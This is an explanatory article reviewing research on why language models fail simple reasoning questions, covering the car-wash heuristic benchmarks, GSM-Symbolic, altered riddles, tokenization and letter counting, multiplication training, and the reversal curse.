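To see how widespread the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and gave them to 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting cue conflicts with a hidden constraint. The models averaged 84.2% on these, but only 61.5% when the constraint was that some object had to be at the destination, as with the car. They scored between 81.7% and 93.3% on the four other kinds of constraint, such as a sofa being too heavy to carry or a shop being closed. Accuracy also rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a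 weak one in 19 scenarios that came in three versions.

A high score on questions like these can be misleading, because a model that has learned to treat driving as the safe answer will get every car-wash question right without taking into account that the car has to be there. A question that removes this constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, can reveal the problem. If the model still says "drive", its earlier answer was probably not based on the constraint.

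CORE-100, the second benchmark in the study, consists of 100 pairs built on this idea. The two versions of a scenario differ by only a few words. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can easily carry. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action and the change of wording reversed it. They score a model by its selectivity:

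S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is the probability that the model's answer is the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is the probability of the same answer after the constraint is removed. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always outputs "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always outputs "walk" has 0 − 0 = 0.

In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models, with seven attempts at each question. The table shows the results for six of the models and for the human raters.

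| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed constraints that were present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so on ordinary accuracy it comes first. It also acted on an absent constraint 18% of the time, which puts it fourth on selectivity. To show how much ordinary accuracy flatters a model, Li and colleagues compare it with the average accuracy over both versions, which equals (1 + S)/2. The difference is

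p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

or half the gap between the two error rates. For GPT-5.4 that is ½ × (0.306 − 0.084), or about 11 percentage points, the largest of the ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score higher than the human raters. Its lead of 0.009 is far smaller than its margin of error of about 0.05, so the two are effectively tied. The human score is also slightly inflated, because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the benchmark.

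Selectivity counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who needlessly drives to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't wash their car. The measure shows whether a model responds to the constraint, but it poorly reflects how much trouble the model's advice would cause.

Some models were still making the original mistake in July. On the 16 pairs where an object has to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time when the constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

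*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found the same weakness when it tested eight models on 100 short puzzles in 20 categories. One of the two hardest categories was questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. The models answered 40% of these correctly on average. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, got none right, and the other six averaged about 53%. These numbers are rough because each category has only five questions.

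### Associations in the training text

These tests describe the failure but leave open why a short distance carries so much weight. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to how often things occur together in pretraining text. In their theory, a prompt contains "keys", details that suggest what kind of problem it poses, and each key leads to a "task", a way of answering. "50 meters" suggests choosing transport by distance. "Car wash" suggests working out what washing a car requires. The model's answer blends these possibilities:

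P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

where z is the prompt, y is an answer, and the sum runs over all pairs of a key k and a task t. Before the prompt has any influence, each pair has a weight π(k, t), which depends on how common the key is in the training text and how often that task goes with it.

Their main theorem compares a shortcut pair, marked s, with the correct pair, marked with a star:

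P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)]

Suppose the training text links short distances with walking ten times as often as it links car washes with bringing the car, and each link favors its own answer equally strongly. The model then gives walking at least about ten times the probability of driving, or roughly 91% if those are the only two answers.

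The theorem assumes that only the two competing pairs matter, that they lead to clearly different answers, and that the shortcut favors its answer at least as strongly as the correct pair favors its own. It also assumes that the rest of the prompt leaves the relative weight of the two pairs unchanged. This last assumption matters most, because if nothing in the question can change that weight, frequency decides the answer almost by definition.

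As stated, the assumption doesn't fit what Li and colleagues measured, because the constraint lowered the walking score in all seven of their models. But Hu and colleagues also give a looser version, in which the prompt can change the odds only by a limited factor, so a large enough advantage in frequency still determines the answer. The invented numbers above fit this version. A score of +5 corresponds to odds of 148 to 1 for walking, and a constraint that adds −3 divides those odds by about 20, leaving about 7 to 1.

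The theory also implies that the failure can disappear once a model has seen both details together in training and learned which one matters. The car-wash question has circulated widely online since February, and Danilevsky told IBM that it no longer works because "It's been learned," but the evidence is mixed. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks asked consumer chatbots a similar question in May, once for each setting. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with their reasoning mode off, and all except 5.4 passed with it on. DeepSeek R1, which had failed in April, passed. Chatbots with web search can also look the answer up, and on a page of later votes published by Opper, one answer cites the results of the original test. Even so, a model may not notice other constraints of the same kind, and the July result for new tires suggests that many don't.

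Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, TrapQA, to look for the errors their theory predicts. One part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks who the scientist is. The other part has 500 everyday choices. In one of these, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brakes, and the owner asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. The table shows how often each model was wrong.

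| Model | Scientists, low reasoning | Scientists, high reasoning | Everyday choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% | 36.4% |

Gemini helped write the scientist questions, which may have made them easier for Gemini to answer. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.38% of the time, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level produced no errors. Many of the original errors also occurred on questions where the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

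This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because Hu and colleagues had no access to the training text and couldn't count how often anything appeared in it. They could only make a rough check, using Wikipedia page views, article length and links to estimate how famous each scientist was. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if frequency alone caused the errors. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.20% of the time in those cases and 13.52% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on how strongly a particular person is linked to a particular award, institution or field. They may be right, but that version of the theory is much harder to check, since few people outside the companies can examine the training text.

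### Numbers that invite a calculation

The distance in the car-wash question may also encourage a model to calculate, because it is a number. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but ask for something that can't work. Someone might want to carry water in a slotted spoon or fill a battery-electric car at a gas station. Each request includes details such as prices, times and quantities, with about six numbers on average. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan.

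The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed less than 30%. These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests and selected versions that strong models had failed. The scoring is also strict. A model fails if it notices the problem but carries out the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the items, even though a plan with a clear warning is much better for a user than one without.

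Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that numbers lead models to calculate instead of asking whether the request makes sense. The requests also differed in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that numbers were the cause. The 19 scenarios in HOB are better evidence that a cue's strength matters, because the cue changed while the scenario stayed the same.

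Wu and colleagues also returned to cases where four of the models had noticed the problem and gone along with it. They asked the models directly about the underlying fact, without a planning request, and the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. So in these cases the models had the knowledge, and the form of the request affected whether they acted on it.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

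If the model only needs to give the constraint more weight, the right instructions might be enough. Jo tried several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts for each. With no instructions the model never said "drive", and telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Jo then added STAR, a job interview format that has the model set out the situation, task, action and result in that order. The success rate rose to 85%, compared with the 30% it reached with the facts about the Honda. With STAR, those facts and some further background, it reached 100%.

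The improvement seems to come from the "task" step. In all 17 successful attempts with STAR, the model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must reach the car wash, "drive" becomes a much more likely continuation.

The improvement was fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jo (2026) found that the short STAR prompt worked every time, including in a further run of 100 attempts. When Jo put the same four steps inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

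Jo's explanation is that the long prompt also told the model to "Lead with specifics", so it answered first and reasoned afterwards. In a separate trial, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which could also have affected the results. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so we can't tell how much of the 100% was due to STAR and how much to the newer model.

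Li and colleagues have a more basic doubt about such fixes, because a test in which "drive" is always correct can't distinguish a prompt that helps the model notice the constraint from one that just makes it say "drive" more often. They therefore tried three prompts on both halves of CORE-100, with four models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions that the goal required, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources, similar to the "task" step in STAR. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model showed a statistically significant improvement, with the third prompt raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041.

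GPT-5.4 had the most obvious room to improve because it missed about half of the constraints that required an object to be at the destination. Listing the conditions raised its accuracy by only 0.004 when a constraint applied, and increased the rate at which it applied absent constraints by 0.049. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but left its ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a conventional test would have missed the drop.

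A combined score can also hide the problem. Listing the conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's score on all 500 HOB prompts from 51.2% to 57.8%, counting a prompt as correct only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. On the prompts where a constraint applied, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a request is feasible helped both models they tested. The same doubt applies to this result, because every request in their benchmark is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would do very well.

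Li and colleagues tested only one wording of each prompt and did not test STAR. GPT-5.4 also improved on the HOB prompts where a constraint applied, from 71.8% to 82.4%, so the evidence from their two benchmarks is not entirely consistent on whether listing the conditions helps. A simple test of STAR would be to use it with a question about going to the car wash for a gift card and see whether the answer is still "drive". Neither of Jo's studies included such a question.

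## Why does accuracy fall when a familiar problem is changed?

The car-wash question misleads models because familiar text links short distances with walking. Familiar text can also make a right answer easier to produce, so a model may do worse on a less familiar version of a problem, even if people would find it no harder. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict internet text should be more accurate when the task is common in that text, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely text. (Autoregression means predicting a sequence one item at a time from the items before it.) They expected this even for tasks with a fixed rule and a single right answer, where the likelihood of the text should not matter.

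### Decoding a cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, so it is much more common online than any other shift. Decoding means moving every letter back 13 places, whatever the message is.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less likely versions of each. For the first version, they replaced some words with others of the same length, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the second, they shuffled the words of the first to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When GPT-4 was given encoded sentences, it decoded 51% of the likely ones correctly but only 13% of the least likely ones. Its mistakes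 could be quite fluent. It decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users", where both wrong words have the right number of letters.

Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence with prior expectation, gives a way to understand this:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how common that answer is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a first factor of zero, so the second factor wouldn't matter. An imperfect decoder leaves several candidates possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coded letters fit "Annathon" 20 times as well as "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" is 100 times as common. "Annabeth" is then 5 times as likely to be the answer. If the decoding improved so that the letters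 fit "Annathon" 1,000 times as well, "Annathon" would be 10 times as likely. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does.

They found similar differences in other tasks.

| Task for GPT-4 | What changed | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
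| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

In another example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts and said that step-by-step prompting could raise accuracy considerably. They claimed that some versions of a task are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones.

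Reasoning models are a good test of this account, because writing out the steps should make the decoding more reliable. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It decoded much more accurately than GPT-4, but still got 92% of the most likely sentences right and only 47% of the least likely. The rarity of the task mattered less. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, although it used far more reasoning tokens for the second task. A gap reappeared on harder tasks. For instance, o1-preview sorted words that all began with "i" more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

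Those results are two years old, and a current model that can run code could decode any shift cipher without using probabilities. A newer paper, *TEMPER* (2026), tested wording instead of ciphers. It gave models emotionally worded versions of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a popular benchmark, and 13 of 14 open models did significantly worse than on the originals. A statistically significant drop can still be small. For example, if rewording 1,319 questions makes 40 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, the usual statistic for paired results is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) = 6.7, well above the threshold of 3.84, but accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 points. Emotional wording may also distract a model for reasons unrelated to how common it is, so the result supports McCoy and colleagues only loosely.

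### Alice's brothers and sisters

Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of this problem that differed only in the numbers, all seven or lower. They tested each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts.

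GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another. Across the versions, GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models averaged below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

Nezhurina and colleagues asked three easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original problem did well on all three. The question about the girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and also requires counting Alice. The models could evidently read the numbers, add one and treat Alice as a girl, but they often failed to combine these steps when the question was about her brother.

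Reasoning models did better, but several still performed unevenly. DeepSeek R1 scored 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning scored 0.3% on the friends problem and 94% on MATH-500. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, averaging over 70% on three related problems, and their scores varied little between versions.

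The study shows that a model can score high on benchmarks and still fail a simple problem. It is much weaker evidence about how common such failures are, because Nezhurina and colleagues used only a handful of closely related problems, a limitation they acknowledge. The leading models they tested also date from early 2025 or earlier.

### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, applied the same idea to more problems. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions and gave them to 25 models. In another set, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

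| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The two kinds of change should be considered separately because the evidence for each has different weaknesses.

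New names and numbers had a modest effect, and almost none on GPT-4o. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that chance could account for much of the variation between sets of questions. If a model has probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is

√[p(1 − p)/N]

For Llama3-8b-instruct, with p = 0.74 and N = 100, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. A score of 74% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 65% to 82%. The model's scores on the 50 sets of new questions were within that range, from about 69% to 81%.

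The new numbers could also be larger. One GSM8K question is about a child with 62 toys, but the template made from it uses a total between 100 and 500. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers, even when they set up the problem correctly. For Phi-3.5-mini, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that it would get all three sums in this question right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template can't establish what happened in the other 99.

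Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later found the same shift towards larger numbers across the main dataset. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a statistical model that allowed some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. To account for the size of the numbers, they gave every question a score

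γ = Σ log₁₀ n

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For the toy question, with 62 toys in total, 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, γ is 5.1. A version with 300, 40, 60 and 50 has a γ of 7.6. Allowing for this score removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Changing the format of the prompt also mattered. For five of the eight models, the effect stopped being significant in all four of the other formats that Długosz and colleagues tried.

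A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small drop, because 100 original questions are too few to detect one reliably. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under the assumptions that Ivanova and colleagues prefer, but they don't think such tests matter much to their main argument. The evidence that new numbers alone make strong models less accurate is weak for English but may be stronger for other languages. An abstract published by Mila, a Canadian research institute, describes a similar test in nine languages, where changing the digits caused large drops in accuracy in many of the languages with little training text.

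### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, each without the extra clause, but this did not restore the models' accuracy.

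*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) suggested that the models had learned to turn statements into operations, so when a problem mentions that some of the kiwis are small, they subtract those kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, offers a more charitable explanation. People who write mathematics problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so it may be reasonable for a model to leave the small kiwis out of the count.

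Apple did not release these questions, so the post is based on a new set. Claude Opus 4.6 added clauses meant to be irrelevant to about 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. GPT-4o provides the most informative comparison because the version tested dates from 2024, the year Mirzadeh and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost 32 points.

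The check may have been too strict. It removed clauses giving last month's price and the weight of last season's bags, although neither should change a calculation about the present, but kept one about days off in an earlier month. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two often disagreed about which to keep. A filter like this could remove the most distracting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. Accuracy no longer dropped when either model chose the clauses, so the newer models clearly can ignore many irrelevant remarks. But the experiment doesn't show whether the original errors came from a sensible guess about the question or from a learned habit of using every number.

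### Altered riddles

Riddles make this kind of habit easier to see because the familiar answer is so specific. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash that kills the father. The surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying, "He is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle stumps people who assume that surgeons are men.

In a changed version of the riddle, the father survives and the text says outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. Several chatbots of 2024 and 2025 still answered that the surgeon was the mother, often with a short explanation about gender stereotypes. A random mistake would be unlikely to match the correct answer to the original riddle, as this one does. Image models made a similar error when they counted four legs on a dog that had been given a fifth.

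Similar changes also cause errors on other riddles. A commentary in Fair Observer reports that models break the rules in new versions of the river-crossing puzzle, in which a traveler has to ferry several things across without leaving certain ones together. Unaltered riddles are much less informative. Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers* reports that ChatGPT easily solved a published puzzle about finding which of three switches controls a light, but the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama told the magazine that it may have already known the answer.

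### Leaked questions and learned templates

Toyama's point applies to any published test. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call leakage or contamination, the model can score well without being able to do the task. Its accuracy then falls on new questions because the old score overstated its ability.

Nezhurina and colleagues found a possible case of a problem leaking into training data. They published the Alice problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved nearly every version of it. The model also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but badly on an unpublished variant with both characters. To check whether leakage could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, and it did well when Bob replaced Alice,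 but it still failed the variant with both.

This shows that leakage could explain Claude's results, but not that it did. One month is a short time for a newly published problem to enter a model's training and affect the released version. Claude may have done better on the original for another reason, such as similar family puzzles in its training data.

The Llama experiment also shows that leakage and learning can be hard to separate. The trained model could handle new numbers and a new name, so it had learned a template rather than just memorized strings of text, but the template was too narrow to cover a second named person. A model may fail to apply a template to a problem that fits it, as with Alice and Bob, or may apply it to one that doesn't, as with the surgeon.

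A model's mistakes can help identify their cause. If leakage inflated its score, its errors on new questions should resemble those of any less skilled model. If the model followed a template instead of the text, its errors should match the answer to the familiar version and become rarer as the question looks less like that version. If the model failed because the input didn't present the relevant detail clearly, presenting the same detail in another form should help.

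### Why letters are hard to count

The best-known example of an input that models see poorly is the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". There are three, but chatbots in 2023 and 2024 commonly answered two.

A model receives the word "strawberry" as tokens rather than as ten letters. One common way of dividing text splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", though a single token may cover the whole word when it follows a space. Each token enters the model as an identification number, which the model uses to look up a longer list of numbers that it learned in training. The identification number for "berry" does not show that the token contains two r's. A person in the same position would see three symbols in an unfamiliar script and have to remember how each one is spelled.

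Models learn a lot about spelling from text such as dictionaries, word games and corrections. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and it got 99.9% right. So although the input tokens don't show the individual letters, the model can usually recover them. Recovering and counting them all at once, before writing anything, is harder. If the model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter gets its own token, and the model can count the r's with a simple search of that text.

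A model may also give a wrong answer because that answer is more common in text than the right one. When asked to count the letters in a string, GPT-4 answered 30 for a string of 30 letters and also for one of 29. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to 30 being a much more common number in text. People who ask about the r's in "strawberry" often want to know whether to write one or two near the end, and the usual reply is "two". Nobody has established how much that affects models' answers, but it would produce the same mistake as the letters being hidden from the model.

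Reasoning models have largely overcome this problem. When o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words, which requires access to individual letters, it made almost no mistakes. Extra reasoning also helped current models with the text and symbol tasks in Humanity's First Exam, so a leading model that reasons before answering should count the r's in "strawberry" correctly. But that question is now so famous that a correct answer proves very little about a model's ability to count letters. A model is more likely to make a mistake when it has to answer immediately about an unfamiliar string.

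### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Models also receive numbers as tokens. Llama 3, for example, has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, so a four-digit number takes two. But clearer input would not remove every difficulty with multiplication.

Quanta Magazine reports that in early 2023 a team at the Allen Institute for AI found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. To see why the longer problem is so much harder, take 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652. The last digit of the answer depends only on 4 × 8 = 32, which gives a 2 and carries 3. The fourth digit from the right needs

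4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 = 60

plus 6 carried from the columns before it. That makes 66, so the digit is 6 and another 6 carries over. All eight digits in the question contribute to this one digit, and so do the running totals from the previous columns. A chatbot that writes the answer from left to right has to produce the 7 before it has written out any of this.

Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and their collaborators studied multiplication in small models that had to give the answer without intermediate steps. After ordinary training, models with two to 12 layers (successive stages of computation) all got less than 1% of four-digit products right, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*. Their training had settled into a local optimum, where every small adjustment makes the results worse even though a much better solution exists.

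A model may learn the last digit but not the running total because training changes the parameters in whatever direction immediately lowers the loss. Learning the last digit lowers it at once. Storing a running total helps little unless later parts of the network already use it, and those parts can't learn to use a total that isn't stored yet. Training may therefore never build either half of the mechanism.

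Another training method, which showed the model the intermediate steps at first and gradually removed them, produced a model that got 100% right. The researchers could read the running totals from this model's internal numbers but could not find them in the models that failed. They then gave the failed two-layer model a second training objective that rewarded it for tracking the running total at each step, and its accuracy rose to 99%.

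The two-layer design that failed under one objective succeeded under another, so it had enough capacity. Adding layers didn't help because the next-token objective gave the model no useful way to learn the procedure. The fix is specific to multiplication and required knowing which intermediate quantity mattered. Large models have a more general workaround, which is to write out the partial products or use a calculator, so the result mostly concerns what a model can work out before it writes anything.

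### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a model small enough to show how its training data determines which problems it fails. The model works on the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty space and a full stop. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, the rest list which tile moves at each step, and the full stop marks the end.

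Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved them with a fixed algorithm and trained a model to predict the next token of the solutions. On 3,000 new random boards, the model made the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 and solved two more with different moves. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model could not have done this by memorizing solutions. It had learned a procedure that works on nearly any random board.

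Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from completion. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million training boards would probably contain none. Failing on boards this close to solved therefore added practically nothing to the training loss.

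The training data did contain nearly solved boards indirectly, because every solution passes through one just before the final move. But the sentences don't include these later boards, so the model has to work them out from the starting board and the moves so far. It had a million examples of finishing a puzzle after a long series of moves, and almost certainly none of finishing one that started nearly solved. These look like the same skill to a person, but nothing in the training data led the model to treat them as one.

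Leakage can't explain this failure because the test boards were new, and hidden input can't explain it because every tile had its own token. The model had a procedure that fitted its training data almost perfectly, and it applied that procedure with high confidence to a case where it didn't work. Large language models learn from far more varied text, so their gaps are rarely this clear-cut. Adding easy boards to the training set would probably close this gap, but the same fix is harder for a general chatbot because its developers would first have to think of the easy cases that nobody wrote down.

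## Why can a model hold a fact and fail to use it?

Bhatia's puzzle model failed on boards unlike any in its training data, but models can also fail to use facts they have clearly learned. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The errors on TrapQA's scientist questions were similar, since the models often gave the same facts correctly when asked for them separately.

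### Facts that work in one direction

The Tom Cruise failure got its name from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that mentions B and asks for A. Few people know in which order a company's training text gives real facts, so Berglund and colleagues tested invented ones, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote each fact 30 ways and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results, which means they trained it further on this small dataset. Thirty facts always had the name first, 30 always had the description first, and 30 more appeared in both orders to give the model examples of reversed facts.

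For the facts with the description first, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For the facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. In that reverse test, it assigned the correct name about the same probability as a random name from the dataset, so it hadn't made even partial progress. Using larger models or more invented facts made no difference.

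GPT-4 could reverse a fact perfectly well if the fact was in the prompt, so the problem isn't one of logic. It probably comes from what training changes. When a name n precedes a description d, training lowers the penalty −ln p(d | n). The reverse question depends on p(n | d). Bayes' rule links the two:

p(n | d) = p(d | n) × p(n)/p(d)

A language model predicts a title from a name and the name from the title in separate computations, and training includes no check that the two agree. A simplified picture is a table with a row for each thing a prompt might mention and a column for each possible continuation. Training on a sentence that mentions Daphne Barrington and then "A Journey Through Time" raises the number in her row under that title, but doesn't change the number in the title's row under her name.

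A real network isn't a table, and one update could in principle change both. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update changes the model's representation of the name to include information about the description, because that lowers the loss. Changing the representation of the description would help only with some future question. They offer this as a sketch, not a tested explanation.

To look for the same effect in real facts, they asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. Since the pairs included only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly, the fair comparison is between 33% and 100%.

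Base models from the Llama-1 family were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so the gap probably isn't explained just by the reluctance to discuss private individuals that GPT-4 may have learned in post-training. People also find it harder to name the child, since far more has been written about Tom Cruise than about his mother. This makes the invented facts stronger evidence than the questions about celebrities.

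### What reduces the reversal curse

The most direct remedy is to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training passage twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but with names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed facts. They attribute the problem's persistence in models trained on trillions of tokens to the fact that people write about a few things constantly and most things very rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order.

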